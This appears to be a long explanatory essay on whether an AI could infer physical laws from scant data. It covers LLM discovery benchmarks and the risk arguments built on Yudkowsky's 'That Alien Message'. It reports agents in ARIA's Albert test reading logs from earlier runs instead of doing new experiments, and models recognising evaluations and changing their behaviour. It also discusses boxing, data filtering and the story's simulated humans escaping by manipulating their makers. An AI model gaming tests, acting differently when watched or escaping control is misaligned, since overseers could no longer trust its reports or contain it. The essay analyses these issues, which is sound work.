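| Farther distance divided by nearer | Sets at each distance | Total frames |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 15 | 90 |
| 1.1 | 764 | About 4,600 |
| 1.01 | 70,000 | 420,000 |
| 1.00000016 (an apple falling one metre on Earth) | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

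The number of frames matters much less than where the probe goes. Following one path for longer also helps, because small differences build up. A slightly oval orbit closes on itself if n is 2, but if n is 2.1, its point of closest approach moves round by about 19.5 degrees every lap. For an orbit whose radius varies between 180 and 220 pixels, this displaces the probe by up to 7 pixels within one lap, which is 70 times the measurement error. Thirty frames spread over that lap would therefore be plenty.

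These figures assume that the observer starts with two candidates and no preference between them. A system trained on our physics might favour n = 2 by 1,000 to 1, and it would then need about ten bits of evidence against n = 2 to reach even odds.

The tester would repeat the test with many exponents and different numbers of frames, and plot the system's success rate next to the ideal observer's. The tester could then ask the system to launch a probe at a target farther away than anything in the data. The probe would miss if the system reported that n was 2.1 but aimed as if n were 2.

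### Watching a collision and staging one

The table assumes that somebody can put the probe where it is needed. A system that can itself move the probe ten times farther away needs 12 frames, while one that can only watch the apple needs 2 × 10¹⁵.

For *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built LongChang, a set of simulated rooms in which an LLM can push, throw and carry balls and boxes. In one room, a red ball and a blue ball collided and each took on the other's colour. When they collided again, the colours changed back. Colliding balls might exchange colours, or each ball might flip between red and blue whenever something hits it, and an intervention can settle which is true.

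When a red ball hits a blue one, the result is the same whether the balls exchange colours or each flips to the other colour. Each such collision therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a million of them would not change the odds between the two explanations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made two red balls collide. Exchanging colours would leave both red, and flipping would turn both blue. They stayed red, so this one collision ruled out flipping.

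If a camera had happened to record two red balls colliding, watching would have been enough. Intervention matters most when the decisive event rarely or never happens by itself, as in Cavendish's experiment with lead balls.

Experimenting also lets a system separate causes that have been occurring together. In LongChang's one room with ordinary physics, another model, DeepSeek-Flash, noticed that a ball went farther after a push on a grey tile and concluded that the tile had less friction. But the ball was already moving before each push, and differences in its starting speed could explain the result. Yang and colleagues point out that stopping the ball first would have made the comparison fair.

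### Language models in altered worlds

NewtonBench is probably the best-known test of this kind. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), it has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each with a modified version of a standard law, and the LLM chooses which experiments to run. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses the benchmark and counts a law as correct if its mathematical form is right, whatever the values of its constants. It separately checks the law's predictions on 5,000 inputs.

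In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) report that leading models solved roughly 30% of NewtonBench's complex tasks and that a little noise halved their performance. They also object that NewtonBench's laws keep a familiar form, which narrows the model's search from the start.

Their own benchmark has 22 stranger worlds. Some contain invisible particles or forces that change with time. In one, according to *EvoSCM* (2026), the force follows an unusual power of distance, much as in the n = 2.1 design. The LLM places test particles, chooses their speeds and charges, and gets back their positions with about 5% noise. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion.

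To pass, the program must predict the paths of new particles with a squared error below a tenth of the natural variation in their positions. The explanation must also score at least 0.9 out of 1 on a rubric that people wrote and another LLM applies. The strongest of the 11 models passed about half the worlds, and consistently failed where something was hidden, such as an unseen type of particle. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, which is a good reason to score both and fits what Vafa and colleagues found with orbits.

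Wiemann and colleagues also ran a version in which the computer picked the experiments at random. The open-source models did about as well as when they picked the experiments themselves, so their choices can't have helped much.

LongChang gives the model the least help of these tests. The prompt tells the model to explore freely and report what it learns, without mentioning that the physics might be unusual. Fourteen rooms each have one altered law, such as heavier objects falling more slowly. A report counts as a discovery only if an LLM judges that it states the whole law correctly and that the recorded experiments support it.

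GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. Claude Opus 5 stated the right law equally often, but none of its reports had adequate support. Experiments supported 97.6% of GPT-6 Astra's reports, but most described only part of the law. For example, in a room where red balls attract each other with an inverse-square force, one report established the attraction, but the model had not measured how the force changed with distance.

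Yang and colleagues varied the conditions to see what was holding GPT-6 Astra back:

- Telling it to look for altered laws and giving it a clue raised its discovery rate to 28.6%.
- Taking away its ability to build apparatus reduced the rate to 4.8%.
- Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 made no real difference, because it usually stopped after about 40.

The model was limited by stopping its questions too early, not by the amount of available data. False alarms were also common. In the room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36.1% of the reports from all 12 models for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations.

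*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (June 2026), from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a test that went beyond physics. The system tested, Albert, assigns different jobs to copies of an LLM. One proposes hypotheses and experiments, another chooses which to pursue, and a third operates the simulated instruments. ARIA put Albert into five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules, and let it work for up to 24 hours.

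Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world with GPT-5.5 and two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the cause-and-effect world, it found every rule with Gemini 3.5 Flash and all but one with GPT-5.5. In the physics, ecology and genetics worlds, it found no more than three of the five rules with either model.

The scoring is generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world, kept the best run, and did not penalise wrong rules. If a model had a 30% chance of finding all five rules in a single run, it would find all five in at least one of three runs about 66% of the time. ARIA keeps the details of the worlds secret so that future models cannot learn them in training. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how strange the rules are.

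ARIA also found that information had leaked between early runs. Agents could see old logs and shared folders, and they sometimes tried to read previous attempts instead of doing new experiments. A tester who missed this would have credited Albert with discovering rules that it had looked up. ARIA calls the behaviour "not irrational", since old logs are useful evidence, and now isolates the runs from one another.

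All of these tests give the model numbers or descriptions. *InfiniteWorld* (Zhang, Cheng and Peng, 2026) used video instead, and the models could only watch. The videos showed simulated scenes with altered gravity, friction, bounciness or air resistance, or with a force that pushes moving objects sideways. Most of the questions were multiple choice. Zhang and colleagues also asked every question without the video, which measures how much a model gets from the wording and from what it already knows.

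OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.7% without the video and 55.9% with it. Shuffling the frames lowered its score to 43.8%, which means much of the benefit came from seeing events in order. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, mostly answered that nothing was unusual even when the video showed altered physics.

| Test | What the system receives | Can it intervene? | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench | Results of numerical experiments | Yes | About 30% of complex tasks |
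| DiscoverPhysics | Noisy positions of particles | Yes | About half of 22 worlds |
| Albert | Readings from 3 to 6 simulated instruments | Yes | All five chemistry rules, but at most three of five in physics |
| LongChang | Positions and motions of objects | Yes | 16.7% of runs |
| InfiniteWorld | Video | No | 55.9%, against 36.7% without the video |

The percentages are not comparable because the tasks and scoring differ so much. But the tests do show that LLMs can find some laws they have not read, which counts against the view that they can only repeat their training data. The tests are weaker evidence about what a model could infer from a webcam, because those that require it to work out a law and state it in its own words do not require it to find objects in pixels, and the video test is mostly multiple choice.

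### An unexplained binary file

A 2022 contest on LessWrong tested, on a small scale, the idea in Yudkowsky's story about decoding messages from the stars. *Contest: An Alien Message* gave readers two weeks to decode an unexplained binary file, and according to *Alien Message Contest: Solution*, they did it in two days.

The solvers first recognised that the file was a list of "doubles", the standard format in which computers store decimal numbers. One of them noticed that a number was sometimes half of an earlier one. After more experimenting, this solver found that some numbers were 1 more than the product of two neighbouring numbers, and others were the difference between two neighbours. For example, these rules give 2 and 1.5 from 2 and 0.5. The file came from a variant of a tag system, a procedure that repeatedly takes items from the front of a list, computes new ones from them and adds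 those to the end.

This success supports the idea that people can work backwards from raw bits to the rule that produced them. The solvers could run no experiments, and nobody had told them what the numbers meant. But they had advantages that a mind looking at webcam frames would lack. One participant was disappointed that the encoding was so trivial. Programmers see doubles all the time, and in the contest's backstory NASA had measured a continuous signal and stored it in that format, so the first layer of the code was human. The numbers also contained no camera noise, and the solvers had good reason to expect a short rule because somebody had set them a puzzle.

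A later post, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, set a harder version. The hidden program was about as long as the previous one but took nearly ten minutes to run. At that speed, testing a million guesses one after another would take 19 years, so the post gave hints about the program's length and the operations it used. Such hints can greatly reduce the search, so a fair account of any solution has to include them.

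### Models trained only on old texts

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The test is attractive because it uses a real law that is as deep as any we know, whereas the makers of artificial worlds have to invent laws that are hard to guess but still possible to find.

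Other tests are cheaper to run. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had earlier suggested testing models on a discovery too recent for them to know about. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical vocabulary. This makes recall harder, but the model's training data still covers the discoveries, so it may recognise them.

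Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built a small model of the kind that Hassabis's test would need, with 3.3 billion adjustable numbers. He trained it on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1900, with extra training on physics texts by Newton, Faraday, Maxwell and others. He then gave it experimental results that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. At one point it reportedly concluded that light comes in separate pieces, close to what Einstein proposed in 1905. It also reportedly explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers.

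One good sentence among many odd ones is weak evidence, because the person reading the answers knows which sentence to pick out. The failures are hard to interpret too, since a model this small might not have understood relativity even if its training texts had covered it. A useful control would be to train a model of the same size on texts that include general relativity and check whether it can explain the theory. If it can't, Hla's model was too small to pass the test.

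*Introducing talkie* announced a larger model of this type, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, about 12 times as much text as Hla used. Willison (2026) names its makers as Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford. Its training text includes material from up to 15 years after general relativity, so it could not take Hassabis's test, but it could serve as a rough control or be tested on whether it can anticipate discoveries from later in the 1930s.

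Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. Hla says that every document in his *Pre-1900 Corpus* was published before 1900. But the displayed sample includes a Montana newspaper that ran from 1886 to 1946, so the filter works only if each item's date is right. In a Hacker News discussion of a comment by eqmvii, one user listed other ways later knowledge could get in, such as footnotes, annotations and mislabelled documents.

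Another user in that discussion, gwern, argued that people decide which old documents to preserve, reprint and scan, and may have kept some because they turned out to be on the right track towards relativity. The collection could then contain a clue about which ideas mattered, even if every document were correctly dated.

A clean pass would show that an AI can get from known physics to a new theory, as in the later steps of Yudkowsky's argument. It would not confirm the claim about the apple, because the model would start with two centuries of physics instead of three frames.

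The historical test is also passive in its simplest form, because the model can only read about experiments that people happened to do. A team of historians and physicists could make it interactive by supplying the results of any experiment the model requested, as long as that experiment was possible at the time.

### Whether language models can make Einstein's leap

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects today's language models to fail such tests. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from given principles, induction finds patterns in many examples, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. He thinks LLMs are good at induction and rapidly mastering deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the kind of abduction that led Einstein to general relativity.

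His main argument is that Einstein had almost no errors to learn from. Experiments had shown that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on, to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory fitted nearly everything except Mercury's orbit, and astronomers blamed that discrepancy on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had very little error to reduce. A system looking for short descriptions might have added a planet rather than adopt curved geometry, because curved geometry makes a theory more complicated at first and simpler only later.

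Zahavy concludes that Einstein's principles came from imagining what a falling person would feel. An LLM has no physical experience of falling. He hopes simulated worlds in which an AI can act will fill this gap, because the AI could cut the cable of a simulated lift and see what happened inside.

Zahavy accepts that an LLM given Einstein's principles could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, so the cut-off date in Hassabis's test is very important. By Zahavy's account, Einstein had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in 1907, and it was in print well before the end of 1911. A model with a 1911 cut-off could read the idea and skip the leap that Zahavy considers impossible, though it would still face the mathematical work that took Einstein years. A cut-off at the end of 1906 would test whether a model could make the leap itself.

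The claim that there was nothing to learn from seems too strong, because Newton's theory had gravity acting instantly at a distance, which conflicted with special relativity. Zahavy agrees that an AI searching the literature might spot such a contradiction, though he thinks resolving it is a separate problem. A system that judged theories by their consistency with each other, as well as by their fit to the data, would have had a large error to work on. Vulcan was also a reasonable guess, since astronomers had found Neptune in 1846 by applying the same reasoning to the orbit of Uranus.

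The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports a further concession that LLMs can manage ordinary abduction, meaning they can pick the most plausible of several known explanations. GPT-6 Astra's best work in LongChang goes a little beyond that. In one room it saw a red ball start moving again after a pause, dropped the test it had planned, and worked out that any push or throw switches off a force on the ball for ten counts of the clock. Nobody had given it a list containing that rule, but the rule consists entirely of familiar parts (a force, a push and a delay), whereas Einstein had to change what "force" meant.

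In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue that new ideas are easy to produce, and that the difficult part is judging which of them is worth years of work. As evidence that AI does not lack creativity, they point to recent mathematics, including an OpenAI model's disproof of a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Physicists rarely write down how they judge which ideas to pursue, so LLMs have little to learn this from, and their training also biases them towards a field's consensus. Shalyt and colleagues found examples of AI discovering new solutions and new equations, but none of AI introducing a new principle or mathematical framework.

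Ian Leslie, who is sympathetic to Zahavy's view, suggests that many human scientists got this judgement from convictions that went beyond the evidence. Michael Faraday, for instance, expected electricity and magnetism to be connected partly because he believed that one God had made an orderly world. In Bayesian terms this is a strong prior, but people tend to remember the priors that turned out to be right. Kepler's faith in a harmonious universe wrongly persuaded him that the spacing of the planets came from five nested geometric solids.

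Despite their doubts, Shalyt and colleagues support both kinds of test. They think that if AI systems could find simple laws in artificial worlds and rediscover old theories, but still discovered nothing comparable about the real world, the obstacle might be physics itself, because the remaining laws may be too complicated or too hard to test. Another possible explanation is that the artificial worlds were too easy, since their designers know in advance that the answer fits in a few lines of code.

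## What the claim does in arguments about AI risk

An AI that deduced general relativity from a falling apple would have learned nothing it couldn't read in a library. The claim matters in arguments about AI risk because it is an extreme case of a wider one, that a capable system can learn much more about its surroundings than its makers meant to show it. That argument has three premises:

1. Whatever a system receives carries traces of its surroundings, including the people who built it.
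2. A sufficiently capable system can extract those traces and work out what caused them.
3. What it works out is enough to plan with.

If all three hold, the system could act effectively in a world its makers had barely shown it.

The first premise is secure, since even a video of a bag of crisps can contain traces of nearby speech. The second is true only in some cases. It fails when two causes leave the same traces, as a planet's gravity and an accelerating rocket do, and it may fail when the system lacks the background knowledge to recognise a trace.

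The third premise requires more than the second because a plan can depend on many facts at once. If a plan needs 20 independent facts and the system has a 90% chance of being right about each, the chance that it is right about all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The system could correct a mistake before the next step depended on it if it could act in small steps and watch the results, but not if it had to work everything out in advance.

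### How the story ends

In *That Alien Message*, the grids turn out to be frames of a video. After thousands of years, people on Earth can see tentacled creatures moving objects and making signs, apparently to teach them the word "rock". The people infer that the creatures are not very intelligent and guess how such creatures evolved. They also conclude that their own universe is a simulation running on the creatures' computer, and they decide to escape the simulation.

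A million years later, the aliens explain how to signal back. Within about half an hour of alien time, the humans have studied the aliens' psychology and persuaded them to provide internet access. The humans read a few of the aliens' physics papers and learn "far more from their experiments than they had". They then solve the aliens' version of the protein folding problem and arrange for someone to make tiny machines that give them power over the outside world. The escape takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

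The humans represent the AI, and the aliens represent its developers. But the humans see 100,000 frames, far more than three, before they can reply. The frames arrive once every ten years and total about 52 gigabytes. Frost's adaptation puts the total at 167 minutes of video. After that, the aliens teach the humans a language, connect them to a network and give them the results of alien physicists' experiments. By the last part of the story, the humans are therefore much more like an AI that has read the scientific literature than a machine watching an apple.

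One commenter on the adaptation called it a fun story but a really bad analogy for AI risk, because the humans have a universe's worth of computing power and can run real experiments, whereas an AI has only the hardware its makers provide. (The experiments would teach the humans only about their own simulated physics, so the computing power seems the bigger advantage.) The commenter also pointed out that a real AI would come after many weaker ones, whose misbehaviour could serve as a warning. Another commenter agreed that the analogy was poor but thought it gave a reasonable sense of why a vastly superhuman AI with the wrong goals would be a problem.

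The speeds are also very different. Fitting half a billion years of thinking into three days means thinking about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimate that a superintelligence on existing hardware could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do about 82 years of thinking in three days.

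The inference about the aliens' minds is probably the weakest step. The first commenter objected that nobody could watch a video of a five-dimensional creature touching a rock and deduce how it reproduces. An early reader of the original had similarly doubted that a video of a falling rock could reveal human psychology. In the story, the aliens provide the missing evidence by starting a conversation.

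### Whether a system can be kept ignorant

The premise is first used to argue against the hope that a developer can make an AI safe by limiting what it sees. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that sceptics once expected developers to seal off a dangerous system and let it talk only to trained gatekeepers. They now find the idea quaint, because companies connect their AIs to the internet, let them run code, and give them people's emails, photos and calendars.

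They also repeat an older reply about a confined AI that may talk to only one person, Alice. If its makers hope to get miraculous new technology through her, Alice would have to follow instructions she didn't fully understand, and she would in effect become the AI's arms and legs. This is a good argument, but it concerns the AI's output. It doesn't require the AI to infer much from little information, since people who want a cure for cancer will presumably give it everything they know about cancer.

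Developers still restrict inputs in one way, by removing dangerous subjects from training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Models of this size did not acquire the missing knowledge from the rest of their training, and they resisted later attempts to teach it to them with up to 300 million tokens of text. They could still use the information when someone supplied it in a prompt.

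An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues gave language models extra training on the distances between known cities and an unnamed place identified only by a code number. When asked which city the code stood for, a model could answer "Paris", although none of the extra documents said so. One distance puts the place somewhere on a circle, a second usually leaves two candidates, and a third shows which is correct. The models were less reliable with complicated facts, and smaller models did worse.

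The two results are compatible. Removing a city's name doesn't hide the city if the remaining distances determine where it is. But whether a molecule is poisonous often depends on details that only a test reveals. If a filter removes the test results, the remaining text may not imply them. A more capable model would recover more of what the text implies, so filters that work on small models may fail on larger ones.

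A developer might also withhold the explanation of the data. On LessWrong, one user had come to regard inferring physics from a single frame as close to magic. Another thought it barely superhuman, arguing that a patient programmer could notice that the file was a grid, guess that it showed a three-dimensional scene, and adjust a model of the scene until it matched.

A third participant answered with a megabyte of telemetry, the stream of readings that a machine sends about itself. An ordinary program can compress the file, so it clearly has structure. Someone might notice that the same four bytes in every twenty change slowly. But those bytes could encode a whole number or a decimal, and the value could be a distance in metres or a raw sensor count that can't be interpreted without a calibration table. As with the scale of the apple, more analysis doesn't resolve this. An AI that had read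 the manuals for thousands of such machines would have a much better chance of working out what the bytes mean.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The second use of the premise is to argue that a superintelligence could develop powerful technology quickly because it would need few slow experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares make this case in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement. They concede that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily invent things a thousand times faster. Their analogy is a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. Replacing the horse with a car ten times faster cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, which makes it only 2.5 times faster.

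In general, if experiments take up a share w of a project's time and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If experiments take up half of a project's time, thinking 10,000 times faster only about doubles the project's speed. A ten-year project would then include five years of experiments, and finishing it in a month would mean cutting those five years by a factor of at least 60.

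Yudkowsky and Soares reply that thinking can shorten the experimental part too. A clever enough reasoner might find a faster test, run many rough tests in parallel, or design a complicated one that answers several questions at once. It might build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. Or it might realise that existing observations already contain the answer. Only the last is a form of the webcam claim. The others are more plausible because they involve better experiments or designs that tolerate uncertainty.

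In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky accepts that no mind can expect to eliminate more than half of the remaining hypotheses with a yes-or-no result. This limit gives some idea of how much better the experiments could get. One early reader compared a mind that eliminates half with each observation to one that eliminates a quarter. Starting from a billion hypotheses, the first needs about 30 observations and the second about 72. So if scientists already eliminated a quarter each time, even a perfect reasoner could reduce the number of yes-or-no experiments only by a factor of 2.4. A better analyst could gain much more when one experiment returns a great deal of data, as sequencing a genome does.

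#### Einstein, satellites and the genome

Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity as a case study. They write that the theory went eight years without a test on new data, until the eclipse of 1919, but that careful thinkers already knew it was right because it explained Mercury's orbit. The eight years seem to run from 1911, when Einstein predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by about half the correct amount. He completed the theory in 1915, and it predicted twice as much bending.

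Einstein corrected his 1911 figure without any eclipse observations, so the correction supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument better than the delay does. It also shows the risk of skipping the test, since anyone who relied on the 1911 figure would have been wrong by a factor of two.

Their example of designing for uncertainty is the GPS satellite. Its designers allowed for two clock rates, one with Einstein's correction and one without, so they didn't need to settle the theory first. This works well when there are two known possibilities and a simple switch between them. But ten independent yes-or-no questions give 1,024 combinations, and a new drug can't have a switch for each.

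They also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. That is good evidence that clever people can remove a bottleneck, but they did so by improving the laboratory work.

#### Missing data and unpredictable systems

titotal objects that no amount of intelligence can make up for missing observations. The observations must suit the question, the equipment must match the scale of the effect, and somebody has to isolate the variables. A superintelligence could analyse scientific records much faster than people have, he writes, but "it can't do it without the actual experiments".

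Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to speed up science enormously, yet he accepts much of this. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) gives the example of particle physics, where physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

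Amodei also lists systems that are inherently hard to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days.

A discussion in the newsletter *Understanding AI* partly answers this. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is chaotic and would escape in milliseconds, but fast control systems hold it in place without being especially intelligent. An AI that can act quickly and often may likewise not need to predict far ahead, but the machine with the webcam cannot act.

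One reader on LessWrong asked why anyone would need experiments once the laws of physics fit on a postcard. In principle, someone who knows the laws could calculate the rest, and experiments would only save computing time. That saving can be enormous, because an exact description of 300 two-state particles may take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Practical calculations therefore rely on approximations, and experiments show which ones to trust.

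Protein folding supports both sides. In the story, the humans take about a century to solve the aliens' version of the problem. In reality, the program AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of most proteins well. Its success shows that existing data can contain the answer to a very hard question. But its designers trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and biologists still have to check its predictions when accuracy matters.

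#### How long it would take

Amodei still thinks AI could speed up scientific progress. He expects it to design and run experiments, through robots or by directing people, rather than only analyse data. He points out that scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. On this evidence, he thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten or more times faster. He also expects AI to get round many of the limits over time, for instance by building tools to collect the missing data.

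Amodei is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than his list of limits suggests. They disagree mostly about how quickly a superintelligence could transform the world. Amodei explicitly rejects the idea that it would take only seconds or days. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that physical tests would probably not hinder a superintelligence much.

Their case for molecular machines begins with biology. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that can copy themselves in less than a day, so such machines are possible. They add that evolution builds mostly with weakly bonded proteins because these are easy to change in small steps, and that an engineer could use stronger materials.

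They also cite a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the world's books would fit in a cube an eighth of a millimetre wide, at 100 atoms per bit. About sixty years later, a two-terabyte memory card holds about a fifty-seventh as much in a storage element 0.6 millimetres wide. If that element is also a cube, it stores data about 6,000 times less densely than Feynman's. Feynman worked out what was possible almost without experiments, but building even the card took decades of work in factories and laboratories. An AI would presumably need less time, but the example doesn't show that it could skip that work.

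Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on the outside world. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change society slowly because new methods have to be turned into useful products, which people and organisations then have to adopt. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes one part of their argument, that a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions and learn from the failures. This takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

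Someone who believes the webcam claim would answer that a superintelligence needs very few failures to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor do not really argue about such a machine. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, they consider the usual description of superintelligence incoherent. Their argument is much stronger for companies introducing AI products than for a system that does not wait for anyone to adopt it, though even that system would have to wait for cells to grow.

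### What current models work out about people and tests

The third use of the claim is to argue that an AI could work out who is running it, and why. Language models can already infer a good deal about people from text. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for facts such as each person's age, job and location. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre at road junctions that suggests they live in Melbourne.

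The study shows that a model could do the work at about a hundredth of the cost of using people. It doesn't show that GPT-4 could infer things people couldn't, because the correct answers came from people who had read the same profiles. GPT-4 also already had information about Melbourne's roads, much as the models that locate photographs already have information about what different places look like.

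Language models can also often tell a test from ordinary use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use (Clark 2025, *Import AI 415*). On the scale used earlier for the retinal networks, where guessing scores 0.5, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

Later in 2025, Fortune reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested. During a test for political flattery that the evaluators called "somewhat clumsy", the model said it would prefer everyone to be honest about what was happening. According to its system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model, it voiced such suspicions in about 13% of transcripts from an automated tester. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 also sometimes reasoned about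 being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the results are a poorer guide to its behaviour in use.

These figures show how often models suspect a test during tests, which is little evidence of how often they would be right in ordinary use. Nadeau's *AI pulls back the curtain* criticises a study for comparing "real" and "hypothetical" requests when the researchers had made up both kinds. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a test, and some clue appears in 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations. The clue has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the probability of a test from 0.1% to only about 0.4%. A model would need much stronger clues to be confident, although a poorly designed test may well contain them.

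Nadeau also notes that the models' training text includes examples of people realising that something is fake or that someone is secretly testing them. So this ability, too, draws on a lot of background knowledge.

In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a proposal to train an AI in a series of simulated worlds, so that it never becomes sure it has reached the real one. They think a superintelligence would recognize the real world because it is vast, has simple laws, and contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. The real world also contains a plausible account of how the AI came to exist.

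This is fairly persuasive for a system with wide access to the world. But a system that sees only a little text cannot check how large reality is, and a simulation can include the same books about computers and evolution. If a test begins with an exact copy of a real conversation, no analysis of that opening can show that it is a test. The system could find out only later, if the test environment responded unrealistically to something the system did.

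### Which risk scenarios need the premise

Arguments about AI risk rely on the premise to very different degrees.

| Scenario | What the system already has | What it must infer |
|---|---|---|
| A deployed AI agent misuses its access | Scientific literature, tools and feedback | Details of its situation |
| A model recognises a test | Knowledge of how people test AI | Whether this conversation looks like a test |
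| A model recovers a subject missing from its training data | The rest of the data | Facts that the remaining data may or may not imply |
| A superintelligence builds new molecular technology with hardly any experiments | Scientific literature and great computing power | The results of experiments that nobody has done |
| A confined machine learns physics from three frames | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

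The first two scenarios need only a weak version of the claim, in which a system that already knows a great deal picks up a few more facts. A reader of *That Alien Message* pointed out in 2008 that an AI with even read-only internet access would have no reason to work from a few webcam frames. titotal agrees that a real AI would be much less constrained than the machine in his critique, and he doubts that its limitations would reassure anybody. Whether the webcam claim is true therefore makes little difference to how dangerous a deployed agent is, because the agent can look up general relativity and almost everything else it might need.

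The scenario in which an AI skips experiments needs a much stronger version of the claim. Existing data would have to imply the results of experiments that nobody has done, and the system would have to calculate those results accurately enough for a long chain of steps to work. AlphaFold shows that this can happen for one kind of question after laboratories have answered many thousands of examples. For most steps towards a new technology, nobody knows whether the existing data are sufficient.

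Someone who worries about AI can drop that assumption and keep most of the argument. A superintelligence could run experiments in its own laboratories or through people who did not know the purpose of the work. That might take months or years instead of days, which would give people more time to notice and more physical activity to detect. The strong version of the premise therefore mainly affects how much warning there would be.
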